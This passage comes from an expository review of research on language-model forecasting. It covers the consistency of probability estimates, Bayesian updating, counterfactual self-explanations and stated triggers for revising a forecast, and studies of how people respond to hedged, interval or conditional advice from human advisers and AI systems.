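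The last rule is the law of total probability, which o1-mini broke almost half the time. Consistency on the rule for two events happening together was a much better guide to a model's accuracy here than consistency on the law of total probability, which was a poor guide. (With the paper's other measure of inconsistency, the correlations were 0.77 and 0.06.)

Paleka and colleagues also released 3,000 checks built from 900 questions that will be settled by the end of 2028. Anyone can use them to test whether forecasts on these questions contradict each other, even though nobody can score the forecasts for accuracy yet.

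Making a model more consistent does not necessarily make it more accurate. When the researchers adjusted the answers of another model, GPT-4o mini, to fit one or two of the rules, it became more consistent on those rules, but not reliably on the others, and its forecasts did not reliably become more accurate. A forecaster that knows nothing can also be consistent, since answering 50% to every question perfectly satisfies the first and last rules in the table.

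This experiment changed the model's answers without changing the model. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) trained a small model to forecast and then ran the same ten checks. One measure of inconsistency fell by 15% and the other by 4%, but the model got worse at following the rule about opposites.

#### Newer models

How consistent a model appears depends heavily on the test. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) compared the probabilities that models gave to different outcomes of the same event, and most models did very well. In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) asked each question in a separate session, as different users would, and found contradictions in all 15 models they tested. The questions were about how far a share price would move. One model gave a 40% chance to a small fall and 38% to a small rise, but 82%, instead of 78%, to one or the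 other happening. Someone could bet against these figures and make money whatever the price did.

Andrews and Sarkar used that guaranteed profit to measure inconsistency. It ranged from 0.2 cents per dollar staked for the most consistent model, GPT-OSS-120B, to 20 cents for Mistral Small 3.2. GPT-OSS-120B was less consistent when questions linked two shares or several days, or included a news headline about the company. Irrelevant details, which are common in real conversations with an assistant, could increase the inconsistency tenfold.

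Potash tested whether models from 2026 follow the law of total probability. In each problem, the model received some evidence, such as the track records of several news sources, and estimated the chance that a report was true. In separate prompts, it estimated the chance that one source was careful, the chance that the report was true if that source was careful, and the chance that the report was true if that source was careless. Under the law, the first estimate should equal the average of the last two, weighted by how likely the source was to be careful or careless. The average gap was only 1.5 percentage points for GPT-6.1 Sol and 1.9 for Claude Opus 5.5. Claude Haiku 5.5 had the largest gap, equivalent to about nine points for probabilities near 50%.

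Rewording the question did not remove the inconsistencies in Haiku 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4-Pro, so asking several times and averaging the answers would not fix them. Longer reasoning did not help either, and the two most consistent models wrote the least before answering.

The best current models can therefore keep a conditional forecast consistent when they are given the evidence. But these problems were artificial, with known right answers, and the evidence for a forecast of next spring's mortgage rate is not as clear.

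#### When the numbers disagree

Some forecasters treat a mismatch as a chance to improve. *Conditional Forecasting as Model Parameterization* (Molly, 2025) describes an expert who first puts an event at 10%, then considers a related event and gets 13% from the weighted average of the conditional forecasts. Something similar may have happened in the conditional trees study. When seven of the superforecasters worked through 16 combinations of events, their average forecast of extinction was 0.94%, up from 0.25% in the earlier survey. Two of them accounted for the rise. But at least seven months had passed, so news about AI may also have changed their minds.

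Working through the cases does not reliably improve a model's forecast. In Potash's test, the weighted average was closer to the truth than the direct answer on only 39–49% of problems, depending on the model. The gap between the two is more useful as a sign of likely error, because the direct answer's error was two to five times as large when they differed widely as when they nearly agreed. An assistant could calculate its forecast both ways before replying, and give a wider range or look for more evidence when the results conflict.

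More recent work suggests that a model's reasoning can help resolve such conflicts. Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, had GPT-5.1 search the news and answer groups of related questions. They then trained a smaller model to read each group's forecasts and the reasoning behind them, and revise the forecasts together. On questions published from May to July 2026, this reduced contradictions by 82–90% and improved the Brier score by 9.3%, from 0.152 to 0.138. When the smaller model saw only the probabilities, the score improved by only 2.7%. Two forecasts may conflict because one overlooks a fact that the other takes into account, and it is impossible to tell which from the probabilities alone.

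That is a better result than Paleka and colleagues got by adjusting the numbers, but it doesn't yet cover the conditional forecasts an assistant would need. The groups contained opposites, sets of outcomes of which exactly one must happen, and chains in which each event implies the next. None included a forecast made on the assumption that something else happens. Such a forecast can be checked only if its assumption turns out to be true. If the old house sells, nobody will learn whether 20% was right for the case where it didn't.

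## Can a model say in advance what would change its forecast?

*Analytic Standards* (2015), usually known as ICD 203, is a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence that covers every US intelligence agency. Under this directive, an analyst's report should, where appropriate, "identify indicators that, if detected, would alter judgments". The analyst should also state any assumption that an argument depends on and explain what follows if it is wrong. If a later report reaches a different judgment, it should explain what new information or reasoning led to the change.

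An analyst who names an indicator will usually remember it when the event occurs, but an AI assistant reading the news in February may not have access to the answer it gave in December.

### What makes a trigger usable

The directive leaves the form of an indicator to the analyst, who could comply by writing "a fall in inflation would alter this judgment." That wouldn't be much help to our house buyer, who needs to know which figure to watch, until when, and what to do about it. The trigger in the earlier mortgage answer was more useful: if a monthly report before the end of March shows annual inflation below 3%, the chance of rates above 7% falls from 70% to 45%. It gives the buyer a figure anyone can look up, an end date, and the direction and size of the change in the forecast.

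The assistant has to state how far new evidence would move its forecast, because the forecast alone doesn't reveal this. Two people might both give a bent coin a 70% chance of landing heads, one after seeing 7 heads in 10 tosses and the other after 700 in 1,000. If the next three tosses are tails, the first person's estimate should fall to about 54%, while the second's should stay just under 70%. *Same Answer, Different Future* (2026) found that how firmly a language model holds a belief depends less on the amount of evidence behind it than on the form of the evidence and how the researchers ask.

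A stated size also commits the assistant to a view of the evidence. Under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability,

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how probable the evidence is if the event happens, divided by how probable it is if the event doesn't. A 70% chance is odds of 2.33 to 1 and a 45% chance is odds of 0.82 to 1, so the ratio is 0.82 divided by 2.33, or 0.35. The assistant's forecasts therefore imply that an inflation report below 3% is nearly three times as likely if mortgage rates end March at 7% or lower as if they end it higher. Someone who knows the mortgage market can judge whether that is reasonable.

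The trigger is also a prediction about the model. If the buyer returns in February with a report of 2.9% and the assistant now gives 65%, the trigger was wrong about the model, even if 45% would have been good advice. This can easily happen because the two forecasts come from separate requests, and *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* points out that nothing forces such forecasts to agree. In its example, a model gives a candidate a 40% chance of winning by at least one percentage point but a 50% chance of winning by at least five.

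A model could fail to revise its forecast the way it predicted because it responds poorly to new information. It could also respond well but be unable to predict how it will respond. Researchers have mostly studied how well models revise their forecasts separately from how well they predict those revisions.

### Forecasts before and after a headline

*Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?* (Yuan, Ding and Vlachos, 2025) compares how models and Metaculus forecasters revise their forecasts. Its test, EvolveCast, contains 1,613 pairs, each with a yes-or-no question and a news headline. The researchers took new comments under a question as a sign that forecasters had probably learned something. They then searched news from the week before each comment and kept the article closest to it in meaning.

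Each model gave one forecast as of the day the question opened and another, after seeing a news headline, as of the day the article appeared. The researchers classed the change as up, down or none, and checked whether the average Metaculus forecast had moved the same way. The best model matched the Metaculus direction 35% of the time. When the researchers asked only whether the headline should move the forecast up, down or not at all, the best score was 49%. Giving the models every headline so far, instead of only the latest, lowered the scores of the two larger reasoning models. Telling the models what the Metaculus forecasters thought made no measurable difference.

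The test puts the models at a disadvantage. They answered on a ten-point scale, but any movement in the Metaculus forecast counted as a change. A model that stayed at 6 out of 10 would be marked wrong if the Metaculus forecast went from 62% to 63%. The Metaculus forecasters could also have read everything published since the question opened, while the model saw one headline. The researchers conclude that models change their forecasts far too little, but they measure the size of changes with squared differences, which don't show whether a change was too small or too large.

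All six models were small, with at most 8 billion parameters. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) found that larger and more capable models follow Bayes' rule more closely, even before any training as assistants. In *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026), Filbry, Melo and Gal tested models on problems whose right answers they could calculate, such as identifying an invented protein from a series of invented experiments. Models generally broke Bayes' rule when they answered without reasoning first. Modern reasoning models got the probabilities exactly right on the simpler problems and stayed consistent over more than ten results. When they could also run code, they came close to the right probabilities even on problems with no exact formula.

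So current models can do the arithmetic needed to revise a probability. But in the protein problems, fixed probabilities link each protein to each result, and a news story doesn't come with such probabilities. The model has to estimate how much more likely the story would be if the event were going to happen than if it weren't. A good score on problems about invented proteins doesn't show that it can make this estimate.

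### Revisions that anyone could predict

Researchers can also test a forecaster without comparing it with humans or knowing the outcomes. The law of total probability implies that a rational forecaster can't expect its forecast to rise or fall on average. If you are at 70% and know that another hour's thought will take you to 80%, you should already be at 80%.

He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, turned this principle into a measurement. (In probability theory, a martingale is a sequence whose expected next value is its present one.) They collected many pairs of earlier and later beliefs from models' reasoning and fitted a straight line:

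change in belief = *M* × earlier belief + constant

The slope *M* is the Martingale Score. It should be zero for a rational forecaster, because the earlier belief should not predict the direction of the change. A positive score means that high forecasts tend to rise relative to low ones, so updating reinforces the model's initial view.

The experiments covered six models with three kinds of system prompt, on forecasting questions, contested opinions from an online debating forum, and decisions on whether to accept academic papers. When the models reasoned step by step, 51 of the 54 scores were positive. The average was 0.037 for forecasting, 0.086 for papers and 0.103 for opinions. The forecasting average means that if one forecast starts 50 points above another, the gap widens by about two points with each step of reasoning. This small effect can add up over a long chain of thought. Asking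 models to think critically reduced the average score only slightly. When two copies of a model debated each other, none of the 18 forecasting scores differed significantly from zero.

Set-ups with Martingale Scores further from zero tended to have worse Brier scores on forecasting questions. At a Martingale Score of 0.04, step-by-step forecasts were less accurate than answering 50% every time.

Writing style could explain part of the effect. Another model, GPT-4o, read each step of the reasoning and estimated how confident it sounded. Writers often begin tentatively and end firmly, and a model that imitates them would get a positive score even if its underlying belief never changed. Random errors in GPT-4o's estimates lower the score, because an earlier estimate that is too high by accident makes the next change look like a fall.

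He et al. measured only how models responded to their own reasoning, and left responses to outside evidence for later work. If the same tendency carries over to news, a model will give too little weight to a report that contradicts its forecast, and will revise the forecast less than it said in advance it would.

### A written record of what the forecast rests on

Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, describes a forecasting agent that searches the web for up to ten steps. At each step, it updates a short record of its probability, its level of confidence, the main evidence for and against, and the questions still open. An assistant would need similar material to state its assumptions and what would trigger a change in its forecast.

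Murphy tested the agent on 400 questions from ForecastBench, a public forecasting benchmark, and measured accuracy with the Brier Index:

Brier Index = 100 × (1 − √Brier score)

Higher scores are better, and always answering 50% scores 50. Keeping the record raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's score by 3.0 points and Gemini 3 Flash's by 2.0, but did not help GPT-5.4. On questions from prediction markets, it also made Gemini's forecasts more repeatable. The typical spread between five runs of Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 9 percentage points to 3. Repeatability matters for triggers because a promise to move from 70% to 45% means little if the model's answers already vary by 20 points between runs.

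One of Murphy's examples shows a kind of revision that no trigger could cover. The agent had to forecast whether the website WorldAtlas would display the name "Gulf of America" by July 2025. In one run, its forecast fell to 5% after it read that attempts to rename places usually fail, then rose to 65% when it learned of President Trump's executive order. The forecast stayed there through several inconclusive searches, then dropped to 28% when the agent submitted its answer. That last drop came not from a new search result but from connecting two things the agent had already noticed, that the site's pages looked old and that its maps were fixed images someone would have to redraw. The agent was right to be sceptical, and the other four runs missed this connection.

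#### Why Bayes' rule did worse

In Murphy's agent, the model writes down a new probability after each search. Murphy also tried calculating the probability with Bayes' rule. For each search result, Gemini 3 Flash rated from 0 to 10 how typical the text would be if the event were going to happen, and separately how typical it would be if the event were not. Murphy added 0.5 to each rating to avoid dividing by zero, then used their ratio in place of the likelihood ratio. The table compares the two methods on 80 questions, with the same evidence given to each.

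| Method | Brier Index |
|---|---|
| Starting forecast, with no evidence | 63.1 |
| Bayes' rule with full search results | 64.9 |
| Bayes' rule with summarised results | 65.7 |
| The model's own updating | 70.4 |

These are the best of several versions of the Bayesian method, and Murphy tuned them on the same questions, so the true gap may be wider.

One problem is that the formula can count the same evidence more than once. Ratings of 8 and 4 multiply the odds by 8.5/4.5, or about 1.9, which takes a forecast from 50% to 65%. If five websites repeat the same announcement and each is counted separately, the forecast goes to 96%. Murphy reduced this effect by shrinking every step, but that also weakens new evidence. In the simplest version, the best setting shrank each step to a twentieth of its size, so the evidence had almost no effect. The ratings are also a crude substitute for probabilities.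 Asking the model for the likelihood ratio directly worked even worse, because its answers were too extreme and often moved the forecast in the wrong direction.

*LEAP* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) had more success with a similar method. The model judges each piece of evidence without seeing the others and notes where it came from. The system then keeps one item from each source and combines the judgments with a fixed formula. On most measures, this beat a single forecast made by reading the same evidence all together. Removing repeated evidence deals with one of the faults that Murphy found. The baseline in *LEAP* was also easier to beat, because it read everything in one pass, while Murphy's agent revised its view after each search.

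A fixed formula also lets an assistant calculate a trigger's effect in advance. LEAP can remove one item and recalculate the forecast to show how much that item contributed. An assistant could add an imaginary inflation report and tell the buyer how much the forecast changes. If the real report later appeared and the model judged it the same way, the formula would move the forecast by the stated amount.

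### Naming the change that would flip an answer

Without such a formula, the assistant has to know what would change its forecast. The most direct evidence, described in the previous section, is that the issues models name in advance have little relation to those their forecasts depend on. Researchers have studied a similar question more extensively for simpler decisions.

A counterfactual self-explanation is a model's statement of what change in the input would change its answer. For instance, a model that rates a patient's risk of heart disease as high might add that it would have rated it low if the patient's blood pressure had been 110 instead of 135. Such a statement has the same form as a trigger, and researchers can test it by giving the model the altered case in a new conversation.

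*LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (Mayne, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) tested whether seven models could say what would change their answers. One task was to predict from age and education whether someone earned over $50,000, and the others were about house prices and heart disease. The researchers asked each model about every possible combination of features, up to 1,936 per task, so they knew exactly where its answer changed. They then asked the model to alter each case to flip its answer, first in any way it chose and then with the smallest change that would work.

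| Request | Changes that flipped the answer (income task) | Exact smallest change found (all tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Any change | 97% | 3% |
| The smallest change | 36% | 15% |

When models could make any change that would alter their answer, they often made a huge one. To turn a cheaper house into one worth over $1.5 million, the reasoning model o3 chose the largest house available, with four floors and 10,000 square feet, in 46% of cases. When asked for the smallest change that would work, models usually changed too little to alter the answer. For our buyer, the first kind of answer would be "I would change my forecast if inflation fell to zero", which is true but too extreme to be useful. The second kind would be "I would change it if inflation fell from 3.7% to 3.6%", which would be useful only if the forecast really changed at that point.

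The researchers read 30 samples of DeepSeek-R1 70B's reasoning and found no attempt by the model to predict its own answer. It wrote as if some other model would make the decision. Instructing it to predict its own behaviour raised its success rate only from 21% to 23%. Inconsistent answers did not explain the failures, because 91% of one model's failed changes still failed under all 50 rewordings of the question. Poor arithmetic did not explain them either, at least for o3, which made no errors in 1,000 tests of comparing distances between cases. The researchers suggest that ordinary training never rewards a model for predicting how it would answer in another conversation.

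The test needs a new conversation because models are influenced by what they have just written. Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar (2025), in *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?*, asked Llama 3.1 70B to alter a problem about a box of sweets so that the answer would be 25. The correct answer to the altered problem was 22, and the model answered 26. On maths problems, most models produced a working change less than 10% of the time. Far more of the changes seemed to work when the model could still see the earlier exchange. A buyer who returns to the same chat may therefore get the forecast the assistant said it would give, but get a different one in a new chat.

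#### When these explanations are faithful

*An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026) found that larger models were better at editing a text so that their own answer changed. It tested ten Llama and Qwen models on judging whether film reviews were positive and whether one sentence followed from another. Each doubling in model size was associated with a rise of 12 percentage points in the share of edits that flipped the model's answer. Larger models were also more likely to edit the words that people had marked as important.

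Mayne, Kearns and colleagues found no clear link with a model's ability. The tasks probably explain the difference. Reversing the sentiment of a film review can be as simple as replacing "terrible" with "great", which requires knowing what kind of evidence matters. Finding the exact age or house size at which an answer changes requires knowing how much evidence is enough. A trigger requires both, and knowing how much is enough seems to be harder. EvolveCast is consistent with this, since its models did better when they only had to name a direction.

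Kalyvas and colleagues also asked models to identify the key evidence before making the edit. The edits became smaller and closer to what people would have chosen, but they flipped the model's answer less often. A developer who judged triggers by how sensible they looked could therefore make them less accurate descriptions of what would change the model's answer.

### The case for trusting explanations

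An explanation can be informative without identifying an exact threshold. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) tested whether models' explanations help someone else predict what they will do. A model answered a question, such as whether an employee was likely to leave a company, and explained its answer. A second model then had to predict the first one's answer about a similar employee, once without the explanation and once with it. The researchers measured what share of the second model's errors the explanation removed:

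(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

An explanation that raises accuracy from 70% to 80% removes a third of the errors. Across 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, explanations removed between 11% and 37% of the errors. The tests used 7,000 pairs of similar cases, taken from real data rather than created by editing. The results are good evidence that the explanations contain information about how the models decide.

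The researchers also replaced each explanation with one by a model from another family that had given the same answer. The model's own explanation did better, but by only two to four percentage points. In the GPT-5 family, for example, the models' own explanations removed 35.9% of errors, compared with 31.7% for explanations by other models. Most of the benefit therefore comes from a sensible explanation of the answer, and only a little from self-knowledge. An assistant could probably have another model write its triggers without losing much of the benefit.

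Some explanations were misleading. In 5–15% of cases, depending on the model giving the explanation, all five predicting models made a wrong prediction after seeing it. In one traffic dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car drive on into four men instead of swerving into four women, on the principle that it would not take active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve into the men.

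This result is compatible with the failures in the boundary study. A doctor who says "I was mainly worried about your blood pressure" helps you guess what they would say about another patient, even if they couldn't name the reading that would change their mind. On this evidence, there is some reason to trust a model's account of which events matter, but less reason to trust the numbers it attaches to them.

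### From fixed cases to live forecasts

Apart from the maths problems, the tasks in these studies of explanations have only a few possible answers, mostly yes or no. In a trigger, the model states how far a probability will move, and it could always get the direction right but the size wrong. The experiments also describe the altered case completely and change nothing else. By the time the buyer's inflation report arrives in February, oil prices will have changed and the end of March will be closer. A model could react to the report exactly as it predicted and still not give 45%, so a fair test has to separate the effect of the report from the effects of other changes.

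How the news reaches the model may matter too. The buyer might paste in the official figures or just mention having heard that inflation is down. *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) compares how much models change their answers when a prompt presents a fact as something they learned and when it presents the same fact as something someone said. It reports finding no earlier study that made this comparison.

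Until someone tests triggers on live forecasts, an assistant can supplement its self-knowledge by simulating them. Before replying to the buyer, it could give a fresh copy of the model the same question along with an imaginary report of inflation below 3%, and use the probability the copy gives. That number would come from the model's behaviour instead of its guess about that behaviour, though the model might still react differently to a real report. Each trigger would require at least one extra request.

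## How do people act on hedged or conditional advice?

A trigger that correctly predicts how the model will revise its forecast helps the house buyer only if they act on it. People might trust an answer less because it comes with conditions, trust it more because the conditions make it look careful, or skip the conditions. Much of the relevant research is about advice from human experts and statistical models, and it helps explain later findings about chatbots.

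### Doubtful advisers and uncertain advice

An adviser can express doubt about their own knowledge ("I'm not sure") or about the event ("there is a 70% chance"). Gaertig and Simmons (2018), in *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?*, tested these separately in 11 experiments with 4,806 people. Participants received advice about an uncertain event, made a forecast, and then rated the advice or chose between two advisers. They rated advisers who were "not sure" lower than confident ones. But they did not give lower ratings to advisers who gave a range or a numerical probability, or who called one outcome more likely than another. Participants who chose between advisers tended to pick the one who gave uncertain advice.

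The one exception, according to Chicago Booth's *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence*, was that participants disliked it when advisers who otherwise seemed confident added "probably". It may therefore be better to tell the buyer "there is a 70% chance that rates will stay above 7%" than "rates will probably stay above 7%".

People may react differently to doubtful advisers and uncertain advice because of how they normally talk about uncertainty. *Dealing with Uncertain Situations*, a review of psychological research, notes that people say how "sure" or "confident" they are when they lack knowledge, and how "likely" something is when the outcome isn't settled. A listener could therefore hear "I'm not sure" as a sign that the adviser knows too little, and "70%" as a description of something nobody can know. Listeners also differ. In *When less confident forecasts signal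 more expertise*, Palmeira and Heath (2025) found that people who tend to think reflectively see moderately confident advisers as more expert than highly confident ones, except when the situation leaves little doubt.

People may rate advice highly without following it. For *Are People More or Less Likely to Follow Advice That Is Accompanied…*, Gaertig and Simmons (2023) ran 12 more experiments, with 17,615 participants, to measure whether people follow advice. Ten of the experiments were about basketball, baseball or American football. Participants first made their own forecast, such as the total points in a game, and then saw an adviser's best guess, which came from a statistical model in ten of the experiments. In most of the experiments, they chose which of the two forecasts to submit for a cash bonus. Some participants saw only the best guess, for example 45 points, while others also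 read that there was a 75% chance of a total between 30 and 60.

In the sports experiments, people chose the adviser's forecast about three percentage points more often when it came with an interval. The difference went in this direction in nine of the ten experiments and was statistically significant in five. One of the ten measured how far people moved towards the advice instead:

weight of advice = (final forecast − first forecast) / (adviser's forecast − first forecast)

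If the buyer first expects a mortgage rate of 6.8%, hears 7.2% from the assistant and settles on 6.9%, the buyer has moved a quarter of the way toward the assistant's figure, so the weight on the advice is 0.25. Giving an interval with the forecast raised the average weight by 0.03 to 0.04.

These results give little reason to fear that validity conditions would put readers off, because a condition resembles an interval more than it resembles "I'm not sure". Such a hedge only lowers confidence, whereas an interval shows what else could happen and a condition shows when or why the answer might fail.

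But an interval can make advice more persuasive without making it more helpful. In one baseball experiment, researchers gave some participants forecasts that they had deliberately made worse by adding or subtracting a random error. These participants would have done better by keeping their own forecasts, yet the effect of the interval didn't depend on whether the advice was good. Conditions might likewise make a wrong answer look more carefully considered than it is.

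Better information about uncertainty can still improve decisions. *Uncertain About Uncertainty* (Padilla, Powell and colleagues, 2021) describes an experiment in which people decided whether to pay for salting roads before a possible frost. Those who knew the chance of freezing made better decisions, and trusted the forecast more, than those who saw only the expected temperature. Padilla and colleagues then adapted the task to sending aid to alpaca farmers in Peru before a cold night. People became more cautious when a chart showed a wider spread of possible temperatures, and also when the forecaster expressed low confidence in the forecast. They could use both kinds of information at once, as the buyer would have to do with a probability and the assumption behind it.

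### Relying less or relying better

Reliance is whether people accept, check or reject an answer, which is separate from how much they say they trust it. A warning can make people rely less on every answer, or it can help them judge answers better, so that they accept more of the right ones or reject more of the wrong ones.

Suppose an assistant gives 100 answers, of which 80 are right. The figures in this table are invented to show the difference.

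| Warning | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | All answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72 of 80 | 18 of 20 | 90% |
| Lowers reliance in general | 56 of 80 | 14 of 20 | 70% |
| Improves its aim | 72 of 80 | 8 of 20 | 80% |

The general warning leads the user to reject four wrong answers and 16 right ones, while the better-aimed warning leads the user to reject ten wrong answers and no right ones. A study that measured only the overall acceptance rate would make the general warning look more protective.

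*I'm Not Sure, But…* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) measured how often people accepted an AI's answers and how accurate their own answers were. In the experiment, 404 people answered eight yes-or-no medical questions and could look up anything they liked. One group had no AI. The other three also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, which was right on four of the questions. One of these three groups saw the answers without hedges. For the other two, half of the answers began with a hedge, which was in the first person for one group ("I'm not sure, but it seems...") and in general terms for the other ("It's not clear, but it seems...").

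First-person doubt lowered agreement with the AI from 80.9% to 74.8% and raised accuracy from 63.9% to 72.8%. Both differences were statistically significant. The general wording had smaller effects in the same directions, but these could be due to chance. The next table splits the results by whether the AI was right. Each question had only two possible answers, so anyone who answered wrong when the AI was wrong had given the same answer as the AI.

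| Group | Agreed when the AI was right | Agreed when the AI was wrong | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI without hedges | 88.5% | 67.0% | 63.9% |
| AI with first-person hedges | 90.2% | 52.2% | 72.8% |
| AI with general hedges | 88.7% | 59.9% | 67.9% |
| No AI | 77.9% | 35.3% | 74.2% |

(The columns come from separate statistical models, so the last one isn't an exact average. The group without AI "agreed" with answers it never saw.)

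The first-person hedges seem to have helped people judge when to rely on the AI. The gap between how often people accepted its right answers and how often they accepted its wrong ones grew from about 22 to 38 percentage points, and they did no worse on the questions it got right. However, splitting the results by whether the AI was right was an exploratory analysis. People also still did slightly better with no AI at all, which isn't surprising because the AI was wrong half the time.

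The hedges seem to have reminded people to check the answers. They can't have shown which answers were wrong, because Kim and colleagues placed them at random. People in the first-person group reported searching the internet for 34% of the hedged answers and 23% of the others. They also seem to have taken more care with answers that had no hedge. They were right on 74% of those questions, compared with 64% in the group that never saw a hedge.

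#### When the AI is usually right

A reminder of this kind is less useful when the AI is usually right. In the group with general hedges, people did worse on a hedged answer than on an unhedged one when the AI was right (83.1% against 94.8%) and better when it was wrong (48.0% against 32.8%). If *p* is the share of answers that the AI gets right, hedging an answer changes average accuracy by

−11.7*p* + 15.2(1 − *p*) percentage points

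The result is positive only when *p* is below about 0.57. If the AI were right 90% of the time and people reacted the same way, hedging every answer would lower their accuracy by nine points. People would probably react differently to a system they knew to be reliable, so nine points is only a rough estimate. But a warning on every answer can do more harm when more of the answers are right.

#### The wording people like least

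First-person doubt lowered people's willingness to use the system from 3.25 to 2.91 on a five-point scale. With the general wording, willingness was 3.36, not significantly different from no hedge. This fits the experiments on human advisers, in which people marked down doubtful advisers but not uncertain advice. In the first-person group, 21% attributed the doubt to the AI's own limitations, compared with 7% in the general-wording group.

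The wording that best protected people from wrong answers also made them least willing to return to the assistant. Developers who choose wording by how much people like it, or train models on such ratings, could therefore remove the most protective wording. Stating the conditions under which an answer holds might avoid this conflict by giving people a reason to check without making the assistant sound incompetent, but Kim and colleagues didn't test this.

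### Where the doubt appears

If an answer contains several claims, a warning about the whole answer doesn't show readers which part to check. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, compared more and less detailed displays of uncertainty in an experiment with 192 people. It used the same kind of task as Kim and colleagues, with eight yes-or-no medical questions, half of which the AI answered correctly. Participants could open links in each answer or search the web, and the researchers logged both.

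The first group saw no sign of uncertainty. The second saw a single score for the whole answer. The third saw a diagram of the main claim and the arguments for and against it, each with its own score. The fourth saw the text with uncertain words shaded in red.

| Uncertainty shown for | Agreed when the AI was right | Agreed when the AI was wrong | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 82.7% | 51.7% | 65.7% |
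| The whole answer | 76.6% | 55.1% | 61.7% |
| Each step of the argument | 82.0% | 51.9% | 64.6% |
| Each word | 88.6% | 57.3% | 64.8% |

Shading the words raised overall agreement with the AI from 67.4% to 73.0%. The increase was about the same whether the AI was right or wrong, so the shading did not help people judge when to rely on it. None of the displays had a significant effect on accuracy.

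The diagram of the argument is the closest of these displays to a list of assumptions, and it made people check less. They clicked a link on 31.8% of questions, down from 55.7%, and searched the web on 24.7%, down from 34.2%. One participant didn't check because the AI seemed to have summarised all the key information. A buyer who reads a neat list of assumptions could likewise think someone has already checked them.

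Less checking isn't always worse, though. With the diagram, people searched the web on 33.9% of the questions the AI got wrong and only 15.7% of those it got right. The group with no uncertainty display showed no significant difference between the two. The diagram may therefore have helped people decide when to search, which would explain why accuracy held up with fewer searches. However, the scores for steps, words and whole answers came from different methods, so the level of detail may not be the only cause of the differences between groups.

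#### What people take a percentage to mean

In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) asked 5,151 American AI users to judge a screenshot of a chatbot's answer about plant care, physics or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. Half the versions were wrong. One recommended watering a snake plant every day, and another gave a starting dose of the drug that was five times too high. Some screenshots carried a confidence label or percentage, some showed sources, some combined sources with cautious or confident wording, and some had no indicator. The researchers set high or low confidence independently of whether the answer was right.

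People rated the accuracy of answers marked as high confidence at 3.77 on a five-point scale and those marked as low confidence at 3.62, even though the labels carried no information. The ratings of right and wrong answers also differed by 0.15, so the label affected people's judgment about as much as whether the answer was correct. Both effects are small, and the study measured ratings rather than what people would do with the answers.

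After the researchers revealed whether the answer was right, the type of indicator no longer had a significant effect on trust. That doesn't help much with forecasts, because the house buyer has to decide in December and won't learn the outcome until the end of March. Revealing the result also lowered trust more when the answer had been labeled high confidence, so an assistant that overstates its confidence may lose more trust when it turns out to be wrong.

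Warren and colleagues interviewed eight people and found that they interpreted confidence percentages differently. Some took the percentage as the chance that the answer was correct, and others as the share of the answer that was accurate or that came from the source. One participant thought that high confidence meant the AI had already double-checked the answer, so they didn't need to. The assistant can prevent some of this confusion by stating which event the number refers to. For example, "There is a 70% chance that the average rate will be above 7% at the end of March" is harder to misread than "Confidence: 70%".

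### How often people check

Validity conditions require the reader to check something, and people say they often do. Warren and colleagues also surveyed 1,000 American AI users, and only 39 said they never verified an answer. The most common way to verify one was to look for more information online, and few people asked the AI how confident it was.

In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, people who saw AI answers reported using the linked sources for 64% to 72% of the questions, depending on the group, but clicked a link for only 31% to 35%. Part of the gap may come from what people count as using a source. One participant assumed that the AI was right if the title of a linked page agreed with it.

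In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References in LLM-powered Conversational AI*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) asked 12 undergraduates to use nine AI systems, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and judge the accuracy of the answers. The students hovered over and clicked references at rates below 25% on every system. ChatGPT had the highest rates, at about 22% for hovering and 12% for clicking. These are rates of interaction, not shares of users, and with only 12 students they are rough estimates. People who use an assistant without being asked to judge its accuracy may check references even less.

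People also vary widely around the average. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) used a browser extension to record which pages 199 people visited while answering six multiple-choice questions with help from a chatbot that was right on three of them. Some people checked everything, while others checked nothing. Whether people checked depended mainly on attitudes they already had, such as trust in chatbots, and less on the particular answer. A friendlier chatbot also led people to agree more with its wrong answers.

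If this holds for validity conditions, better wording will do little for people who never check, since they will ignore "check again after December 9", or for people who always check, since they don't need the reminder. Readers who sometimes check have the most to gain. Even then, checking only helps if it leads them to the right answer. Yazan and colleagues found that people who consulted another AI were more likely to answer correctly, while those who used ordinary web search were not. People chose how to check, so the second AI may not have caused the difference.

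### Getting people to think about assumptions

The evidence on assumptions comes from a study of how people review the plans that AI systems write before carrying out a request (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026). In the online experiment, 214 people went through five writing tasks, such as summarising a news article. For each task, they saw an AI's plan and the draft based on it, and rated whether the work was ready to use. They then did one, both or neither of two short exercises before rating the work again and giving written feedback. Three of the five plans contained a deliberate error.

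In the assumptions exercise, participants picked a step of the plan and said what the AI must have assumed, choosing from a list or writing their own answer. In the what-if exercise, they picked the most important step and considered what would happen if it failed or changed.

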